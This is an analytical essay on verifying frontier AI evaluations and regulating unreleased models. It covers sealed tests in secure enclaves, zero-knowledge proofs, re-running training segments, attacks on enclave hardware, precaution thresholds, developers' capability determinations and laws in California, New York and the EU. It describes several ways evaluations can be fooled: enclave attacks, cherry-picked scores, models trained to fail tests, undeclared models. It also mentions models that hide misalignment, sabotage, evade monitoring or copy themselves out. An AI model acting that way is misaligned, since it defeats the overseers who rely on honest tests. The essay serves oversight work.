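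These gaps matter more because the developer was also the cloud provider. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. AVERI was relying on Intel's and Nvidia's hardware to keep its questions from a company that owned the computers, supplied code AVERI couldn't see, and checked the signatures. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a regulator testing a model that the company has reason to misdescribe should insist on a different host and an independent verifier.

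NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

### A sealed test of 200 questions

A regulator also needs a public record of the score and a way to check later that the developer still uses the model that the examiner tested. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed and built a system that provides both. In an invented example that follows their design, a developer claims that its unreleased model correctly answers fewer than 30% of a certain kind of difficult virology question.

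1. On 1 March the developer publishes a hash, M, of the weights, the code that runs them and the settings, such as reasoning effort.
2. The examiner publishes a hash, T, of its 200 questions, the answers and the scoring program.
3. On 8 March both sides send their encrypted files to an enclave, after checking its attestation. The enclave hashes the files and stops unless they match M and T.
4. The model answers the questions, and the scoring program marks 46 of them correct. The chip signs a statement that model M scored 46 out of 200 on test T. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave erases its memory.
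5. In June an inspector asks whether the model that the developer's staff now use is the one tested. The developer runs that model in a second enclave, which loads the weights only if they match the logged hash. The inspector sends a question and a random number, and receives an answer with a signed statement that includes the number, M and the score.

The regulator learns that the model scored 23%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18–29%, which supports the developer's claim for questions of this kind under these settings. The examiner never held the weights, and because the developer never saw the questions, the examiner can use them again on the next model.

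The June check is very strict because changing a single weight changes the hash. This makes it awkward to use on internal models, which companies may adjust continuously. The developer could make each adjustment inside an enclave, which would sign a statement that the new version came from M by a stated procedure. Schnabl and colleagues do this for compression, using an enclave to certify that a smaller model came from the full one. The statement would establish where the new version came from, but that version might no longer score 46.

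The log has to include every run, or the developer could publish only the result it likes. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues (2025) that one frontier lab tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the best. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer would prefer to publish the lowest score. If 27 variants all had a true success rate of 23%, the lowest score would typically be about 34 out of 200, or 17%, by chance alone.

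Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using Amazon enclaves that had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. They report an overhead of 21.7 times the GPU cost, but that matches the price without the enclave. The enclave price is about 48 times the GPU cost. Even so, if each of the 200 answers took 1,000 tokens, the test would cost less than $12 and take 30 hours. At the same speed, however, a model that wrote 20 million tokens in one long hacking attempt would need four months. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the Google pilot suggests that it could be much smaller.

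They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, and a fuller version on a GPU scored 58.9%, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process at once. Such a loss would help a developer that wants to prove its model lacks a dangerous ability, so the examiner should test the version that staff use.

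The June check also requires the developer to run its everyday model in enclaves, and large companies already do something similar for privacy. Google Cloud (2026) describes a system it built with Apple, Intel and Nvidia for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models on customers' data in protected hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement is that weights matching a published commitment, run in a stated model design, turn a given question into a given answer. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure:

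1. The developer publishes the model's design, such as the number and width of its layers, and a commitment to the weights.
2. The examiner sends a question.
3. The developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof.
4. The examiner's computer checks the proof against the commitment, without seeing the weights.

The developer can answer at normal speed and prove only those answers that the examiner later selects.

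The proof works by turning the model's calculations into equations that a computer can check at a random point. Most of the calculations are matrix multiplications, in which a matrix *X* representing the text is multiplied by a matrix of weights *W* to give *Y*. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), the proof combines the entries using powers of a random number *z*:

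Σᵢⱼ *z*^(*ib*+*j*) *Y*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ *z*^(*ib*) *X*ᵢₖ) × (Σⱼ *z*^*j* *W*ₖⱼ),

where *b* is the number of columns in *W*. If *Y* is correct, the two sides are equal for every *z*. If even one entry is wrong, they are equal for only a few values of *z* out of an enormous number, so a random choice almost certainly exposes the error. Other parts of the proof keep *W* hidden. The shortcut also saves a lot of work. For one matrix that Wang timed, the number of terms that the proof has to handle falls from about 88 million to about 4 million.

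Producing a proof is still slow. Gong and colleagues report that the zkLLM system takes under 15 minutes to produce a proof for an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, and that another system takes about 25 seconds for an answer from GPT-2. If each of the 200 virology answers needed one 15-minute proof, the test would take 50 hours, or more if the answers were long.

Wang adapted the method to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but timed only selected components on a single workstation. Proving one matrix multiplication for 24 tokens took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days, and a complete answer requires a great many such multiplications. About 95% of that time went into a part of the proof that concerns the weights and that the developer can reuse for later questions. Checking the finished proof took a third of a second. Wang expects a GPU version to be several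 orders of magnitude faster. Until someone publishes a complete proof for a larger model, 13 billion parameters is the better guide to the size of model these systems can handle.

The main advantage of cryptographic proofs is that the examiner doesn't have to trust any chip maker. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's work layer by layer, puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 3 × 10^−37. But the developer can read the questions, as *NanoZK* makes clear. The developer commits to the weights before it sees the questions, so it can't train the tested model to answer them, but it could train the next one. An examiner can therefore use each secret question only once. Gong and colleagues also show that a valid proof does not establish how large the working model really is.

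The enclave is currently the more practical method for testing a frontier model. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to occasional checks on small models, or to cases where the two sides can't agree on hardware they both trust.

### Re-running parts of the training

A sealed test can't show how the developer trained the model. A training record that examiners could verify would let them check some of the assurances about training that METR had to take on trust from OpenAI. The method is known as proof-of-learning, and a simple version has four steps:

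1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. It publishes hashes of each copy and of the data and code used to get from one to the next.
2. After training, the examiner picks some of these segments at random.
3. For each one, the developer supplies the starting copy, the data and the code to a group of computers that both sides trust.
4. These computers repeat the training segment and compare the result with the next saved copy.

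In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose doing this in a data centre that all parties consider secure enough not to leak the material.

If the developer has falsified a fraction *f* of the segments and the examiner re-runs *k* of them, the probability of catching at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If the record has 10,000 segments and the examiner re-runs 100, she has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 3% of the segments, but only a 1% chance if it falsified just one. Training the model to fail certain tests might take only one segment. A developer would probably do this during post-training, so examiners should re-run a much larger share of post-training than of pretraining.

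Re-running 1% of the segments takes about 1% as much computing as the original training run. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips for 95 days, as leaked data suggest, repeating 1% of the work on 1,000 of the same chips would take 24 days. The developer also has to store thousands of copies of the model.

The method has no known public demonstration on a frontier model. One difficulty is that chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so even an honest repeat may not match exactly. The examiner has to allow a small discrepancy, and a cheat could try to hide changes within it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the detection of code and data designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem, and says that many of the technologies it discusses have yet to be built or tested against determined attack. Other researchers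 are trying to avoid re-running by using zero-knowledge proofs, as in *VeriLoRA* (2025) for fine-tuning and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) for training.

A match shows that the record is accurate, but someone still has to read the data to find out what the developer taught the model. For example, an accurate record could include data that taught the model to fail a biology test.

### Attacks on secure hardware

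Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of the computation, such as timing or memory use. Others interfere with the hardware, for instance by making it access one part of memory in place of another, or restore the machine to an older state. Stealing a chip's signing key would do the most damage, because the thief could then sign a score for a test that never took place. Physical access makes several of these attacks easier, which is a strong reason not to let the developer host the test.

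Defenders reply that manufacturers can fix many flaws once they are found. The attestation lists the version of the chip's own software, so an examiner can refuse any machine that lacks the latest fixes. This doesn't help with a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. A forger would have to break every system to fool someone who requires them all to agree, but could steal the weights or the questions by breaking just one.

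How much this matters depends on the attacker. A company that broke an enclave to forge a score would be committing deliberate fraud, and would need skilled employees to help and then keep quiet. With an independent host and serious penalties, an enclave is probably good enough for a domestic regulator. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could resist a well-resourced state, so rival governments should not rely on those chips alone.

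### What a valid proof leaves open

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from the result. Enclaves and proofs can help a lot with the first problem but can't help with the second. In the invented example, the signature proves that model M scored 46 out of 200, but not that written virology questions measure the ability to help someone make a virus. Scher and Thiergart similarly consider the science of evaluation so immature that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even with perfect security.

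The signature doesn't show that elicitation was adequate either. It identifies the prompts and tools the examiner used, but better ones might have raised the score. Secrecy can make this worse. Schnabl and colleagues' system releases only an overall score, so nobody can check the transcripts for faulty questions or cheating the way METR did in its evaluations. AVERI avoided this problem in the Google pilot because its own staff decrypted and judged the model's responses.

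An enclave could also give examiners more access than they usually get. Trask and colleagues note that many evaluators ask for the weights to study or alter a model's internal activity. Examiners could do that work inside an enclave, and train the model further on worked examples of a dangerous task, without taking a copy away. The developer would have to approve the code, and a refusal would be useful information for a regulator.

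None of these methods can show that the developer has no second, undeclared model. An attestation covers one machine and the model loaded on it, so a company could submit M for testing and do its most sensitive work with a stronger model elsewhere. Likewise, inspectors could have a perfect record of one training run and not know about another that the company never declared. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing as a separate problem, which requires inspectors to account for the use of known data centres and look for hidden ones.

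## Deciding how to treat a capability neither shown nor ruled out

After running every available test, an examiner may still think there is a 10% chance that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Better evidence may take months or never arrive. The developer and its regulator have to act in the meantime, because releasing the model or continuing to use it internally is also a decision. The right choice depends on the evidence, how bad the harm would be, and what preventing it would require.

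### A rule for precautions

A simple rule is to take a precaution when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the probability that the model has the capability and that this leads to the harm, *e* is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent, *L* is the loss, and *C* is the cost of the precaution in the same units.

In a hypothetical example, a harm would cause a loss of 100 units. A filter on dangerous requests would prevent half of that loss but impose a burden of 1 unit, mostly by refusing legitimate questions. If *p* is the probability of the harm, the filter is worth having when *p* × 0.5 × 100 is more than 1, or when *p* is above 2%. A developer who is 95% sure that the harm will never happen would therefore still be wrong to leave the filter off. The general threshold for *p* is *C*/(*eL*), where *C* is the filter's burden, *e* is the fraction of the loss it prevents, and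 *L* is the loss. The threshold falls to 0.2% if the loss is ten times as large and rises to 10% if the filter prevents only a tenth of the loss.

The decision depends partly on the quality of earlier tests. Suppose a model with the capability has a 10% chance of leading to the harm. If the model fails a good test and an examiner still thinks there is a 9% chance that it has the capability, *p* is 0.9% and the filter isn't worth using. If the model fails a poor test and she puts that chance at 41%, *p* is 4.1% and the developer should turn the filter on. In both cases the developer could truthfully announce that the model had failed.

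Experts may disagree about *p* by a factor of ten or more. If the other quantities are fixed, the rule depends only on the average of the possible values of *p*, weighted by their likelihood. With a 90% chance that *p* is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 20%, the average is 2.45%. That makes the filter worthwhile, but an official who uses the most likely value, which is far below the threshold, will take too few precautions.

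This uncertainty also makes further testing valuable. Turning on the filter now gives an expected gain of 0.0245 × 50 − 1, or about 0.23 units. If a test could reveal which value of *p* was right, the developer would use the filter only when *p* was 20%, for an expected gain of 0.1 × (0.2 × 50 − 1), or 0.9 units. The test is therefore worth up to about 0.68 units, or two-thirds of the cost of the filter. But the harm could happen during testing, so developers should often take the precaution first and drop it if the test shows they don't need it.

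The value of *e* is easy to overestimate. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, which Anthropic did not notice at the time. If the filter in the example prevented a quarter of the loss instead of half, the threshold would double to 4%. The calculation would then favor the filter less, but repairing it would usually make more sense than doing without it.

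A company and the public may also use different numbers in the rule. If the company would bear only 1 of the 100 units of loss but the whole cost of the filter, the filter would not be worth its cost to the company even if the harm were certain. Legal liability and damage to the company's reputation narrow this gap, but probably not enough to let the company choose the threshold alone.

### When the possible loss is enormous

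One objection is that a large enough *L* justifies any precaution. If the loss is ten billion units, the filter is worthwhile at any probability above two in ten billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so anyone with a frightening enough story could demand that a company stop its work. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

One reply is that precautions can cause disasters too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If *q* is the probability that a precaution itself brings about the loss, the gain from taking it is

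(*pe* − *q*) × *L* − *C*.

When *q* is greater than *pe*, a larger loss strengthens the case against the precaution. This argument suits a company that would rather not pause, so a regulator should ask for evidence about *q* just as she would for *p*. The argument also applies much better to a pause than to a filter.

Another reply is to compare precautions with each other as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a ban would prevent 55% of the loss at a cost of 20 units, while the filter would prevent 50% at a cost of 1. If the loss is 100 units, the ban's extra 5% is worth at most 5 units, so it can't justify the extra cost of 19 even if the harm is certain. If the loss is 10,000, the ban is better once *p* exceeds 3.8%. A very large loss can therefore justify drastic measures, but only if they prevent much more loss than cheaper ones do.

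A regulator can also refuse to act on a probability unless someone has described how the harm would happen and given evidence for each step. This rule excludes most of the frightening stories, but it could also exclude a real danger that nobody has thought of.

None of these replies gives a threshold below which people may ignore a probability. That is a gap in the rule, but it matters less for the decisions developers have faced so far. After the intrusions of 2026, nobody could seriously put the chance that a frontier model can break into a company's network at a few in a billion.

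### How developers have acted on uncertain evidence

Twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier AI by December 2025, and nine of these policies set capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have had to apply their thresholds several times since May 2025 without knowing whether a model had reached them.

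Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The threshold at issue was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic knew that Opus 4 had more of the relevant knowledge than its earlier models but had not established that it met the threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed release under the weaker ASL-2 standard only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was, so it strengthened the security of the model's weights and added classifiers to block dangerous requests about such weapons.

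In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a virtual computer. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it rated the model High as a precaution and turned on the safeguards that the framework requires before a High model is released.

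The laboratory trial that summer could not rule out a doubling of novices' success, so it doesn't show that either company was wrong. It also compared models with the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's threshold compares them with the tools of 2021. A model could therefore meet the threshold without being more useful than a search engine is now.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It knew the model was good at hacking, but not whether it could defeat hardened real-world systems. The doubt mattered even before release, because OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models apply during development. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, assuming that benchmarks and expert judgement were a good enough guide to how it would perform in attacks on real systems.

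A company could truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" a capability in almost any model, so a regulator learns little from the statement without further detail. The regulator should ask which tests the company ran, how likely it thinks the capability is, and what result would let it withdraw the statement.

A single model can also be on different sides of two thresholds for the same kind of weapon. Anthropic now has two for chemical and biological weapons:

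| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A well-funded team with recent PhDs |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
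| What Anthropic plans to do | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Extend those protections to more uses, and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon |

In September 2026, Anthropic kept the protections for the first threshold in place for Claude Opus 5.5 but did not declare the second threshold met. The evidence is better for the first, because evaluators can test novices with harmless substitutes. For the second, they would have to compare the model with specialists who are scarce by definition, on work that would be dangerous to carry out. Any finding on the second threshold assumes that results on easier work predict performance on the dangerous work. Anthropic also revised the second threshold in May 2026, so findings about models before and after that date may not be comparable.

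### Who has to prove what

Under a capability threshold, precautions begin when someone determines that a model has reached the stated level. If the evidence is inconclusive and the rule has no provision for that, the developer can proceed without the precautions. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and cannot proceed if the evidence is inconclusive.

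The standard of proof sets the value of *p* at which a regulator acts. Suppose that any model with the capability in the filter example would certainly cause the harm. A regulator who required proof that the model "probably" had the capability would wait until *p* reached 50%, which is 25 times the correct threshold of 2%. A regulator who required the developer to be at least 98% sure that the capability was absent would turn on the filter at the right point.

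The "sufficiently far away" test in Anthropic's 2025 policy combined the two approaches by setting a threshold and requiring the developer to show that the model was well below it. This works only if the developer can measure how far below the threshold the model is. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin its policy then required, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

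Safety margins also depend on warning signs coming first. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a milder capability may appear at the same time as the dangerous one, or so soon before it that the next scheduled test comes too late. They describe a test that demonstrates a capability as the latest point at which a developer must act, so a regulator who waits for that result has no margin left.

By February 2026 Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. The report no longer depended on whether the model had crossed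 the threshold. This is a good approach when a precaution costs little, but nobody would accept it for one that cost billions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would have some chance of preventing a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. A critic can attack a specific claim, and the argument may survive the loss of one. That matters because the report lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among its limitations, and a case based only on inability would fail if the models had them.

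A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer only if someone else can reject it. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR did not have to show that the risk was high to reach this finding. A regulator who required a safety case could have rejected the report on that basis alone, but METR had no such power, so Anthropic was free to continue. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

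The policy recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to do so alone. Its own commitments are weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, at the threshold for automated research, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. The policy describes these as goals that Anthropic will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

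### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration threshold

In the autumn of 2026, people who had read much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold. Anthropic counts it as met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two main conditions:

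1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

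Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the unredacted study, concluded that Anthropic had already met these conditions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relied on METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's own position changed in the prospectus for its share sale. The main statements were:

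| Date in 2026 | Statement | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Opus 5.5 system card, as reported by thezvi | Speed-up | At least 1.5 times |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | The company | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Models of 15 July | "Plausible" that they had crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Progress up to October | Already crossed |
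| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | That model | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Expected future models and overall progress | Met |

Much of the disagreement arises because the statements are about different things. METR's review was about July, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra was writing about a later period. The 9 November system card assessed one model, while the next day's prospectus covered the company's expectations. The September estimate of "at least" 1.5 was compatible with either answer because it set no upper limit.

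Anthropic said its November finding that it had met the threshold was based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If the policy had said only "observe", without "or expect", the same evidence would not have been enough. The broader wording is justified because benchmark scores measure a model after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

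The choice of baseline could also change the answer. Suppose a company's index score used to rise by 15 points a year on average and by 20 in its fastest stretch of three generations. If the score now rises by 30 points a year, progress is twice the old average but only 1.5 times the fastest rate, so the company has not met the condition. METR's main estimate compares recent growth with growth over the whole earlier period, so it doesn't show whether progress has doubled from its fastest rate. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, but it also requires a comparison with the fastest stretch.

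It also matters what has to double. The policy's February version described compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities. The policy's example shows how different these are. In a normal year, compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies "effective compute" by 9. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of progress at the old rate.

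Cotra similarly estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. As a rough model, she assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of research rises with the square root of the work done. Tripling the speed would then take nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for good ideas becoming harder to find, though she calls the adjustment very uncertain. By the square-root formula, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. If the threshold refers to researchers' productivity, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported would have put the company far past it, though the evidence for that gain is weak.

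The second condition is much easier to meet because AI's role only has to be plausible. A policy that required proof would have given a different result, since researchers can't rerun the year without AI to see how much slower progress would have been.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's determination. According to Zinner, the prospectus doesn't name the future models, specify how much acceleration the company expects or give a date. METR reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing material that included forecasts for future models. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If a company can meet a threshold based on what it expects of future models, it should have to publish the forecast, or at least show it to an examiner who can say whether it supports the conclusion.

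The determination triggers Anthropic's plans for this threshold, which include keeping logs of all critical development work, using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, and carrying out ambitious security research. The policy does not require the company to pause, but on 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed such a delay. If it is the same one, Anthropic had decided on it at least two weeks before it declared the threshold met.

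## Laws for models that are not on the market

Anthropic wrote its policy so that the acceleration threshold covered models it had not yet trained. Product laws, by contrast, generally begin to apply when a product is sold. To cover a model that its developer never sells, a legislature has to tie the duty to some other event, and a regulator then has to find out that the event has happened.

### What makes a legal duty begin

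Frontier AI laws use five triggers, usually in combination.

| Trigger | Example | Unreleased models it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations, in California and New York | Strong models trained with less |
| Company revenue | More than $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included | Models built by a well-funded laboratory that sells little |
| Placing on the market | The EU's duties for general-purpose models | Models that stay inside the company |
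| Internal use | California's three-monthly risk summaries | Finished models that nobody is using yet |
| An incident | Reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Every model that has not yet had an accident |

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Its duties can therefore begin before the model is finished. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the act's text.

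SB 53's compute threshold may miss important models. If Sam McCandlish of Anthropic counted compute as the statute requires, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, and the law's duties do not apply to them, however large Anthropic is. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which is hard when they can only estimate its compute.

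A weakness of SB 53's revenue test is that a laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework or report on internal use. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it could not be fined under SB 53 for making such statements, because the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

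### The EU's market test

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which systems such as chatbots run on. The Act covers a system once a company places it on the market or puts it into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use". The provision that applies the Act to models mentions only placing on the market.

Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers most internal models anyway. To make a model useful to its staff, a company has to connect it to tools and data, which turns it into a system. Using that system internally in the EU puts it into service. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model built into its provider's own system should count as placed on the market once the system is in service.

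The rest of Recital 97 weakens this argument. It exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 operations. However, its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights.

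A developer whose hidden model writes training code for its next product could call the work research and development, and the Commission could reply that the product depends on it. The Commission's position looks stronger once staff rely on the model every day, but Kwon and Casper say these boundaries are untested.

Another exemption, in Article 2(6), is for systems developed and used for the sole purpose of scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it covers a model built to study deception, for example, but not one that speeds up commercial development. That seems right, since "sole purpose" is a strict condition.

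The EU's Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that these risks include the automation of AI research. Signatories must also guard against insider threats and against models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. But the detailed report on a model, with its test results, is due only when the company places the model on the market. Until then, European officials mostly receive a general description of the company's procedures.

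### California's and New York's reports on internal use

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, except for outside evaluation. The law requires a public transparency report only at deployment, so it requires none for a model that stays inside the company. Large developers must, however, publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

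Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally, this rule requires a summary only if an assessment exists. The developer can't skip assessment altogether, because it must comply with its own framework, but it largely decides how thorough the assessment is.

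New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Under the section published as New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the rule covers development, it applies even to companies that never release a model. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its registration portal. Kwon and Casper note that California has no such register and has to work out which companies are covered. They also note that New York's register identifies the developers but not the models they run internally.

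| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers active in the state |
| Regular report on internal use | None specifically | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, quarterly |
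| Incident report | 2 to 15 days, for signatories of the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Who can check | The EU's AI Office, which can request documents and evaluate models | No independent check; the Attorney General can sue | No independent check; the new office and the Attorney General can enforce |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

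The New York fines come from IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, which also reports that the earlier version allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's would be $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue, although a company could commit several violations.

Amendments also weakened SB 53 considerably before it became law. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and made risk assessments of internal models confidential, among other changes. A State Assembly committee had added a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, but the enacted law does not include it.

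Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. These could fill the largest gap in the other two states' laws if auditors can search a company's records of computer use for undeclared models. Two California bills deal with the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither would help much with a hidden model unless its developer sought certification or another law required an audit.

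### One model, nine months, no sale

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue and offices in California, New York and Dublin trains a model called N in March 2027, using 3 × 10^26 operations. From April, staff use N to write training code and produce data for the company's next product. In June they train it further on the company's private code. In September an intruder copies the weights, but nobody is hurt. The company retires N in December and never sells it.

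| Event | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: training | A general safety framework must be public; it need not mention N | The company must have a disclosure statement on file | Notification within two weeks, if the Act covers N |
| April: internal use | No transparency report | No transparency report | A detailed report only if N counts as placed on the market |
| June: more training | No immediate report | No immediate report on N | An update if N has a report and the change seriously undermines its safety argument |
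| September: theft | No incident report, because nobody was hurt | A report within 72 hours if the theft meets the legal definition | A report from signatories if the breach is serious |
| December: retirement | Three confidential summaries received since April | Three summaries received since April | Possibly nothing about N |

The September row shows a serious weakness in SB 53. Theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. METR considers theft the hardest of the early risks to reverse, yet California's emergency office might first learn of a theft from the next quarterly summary, or after someone has used the stolen model. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception subverts controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

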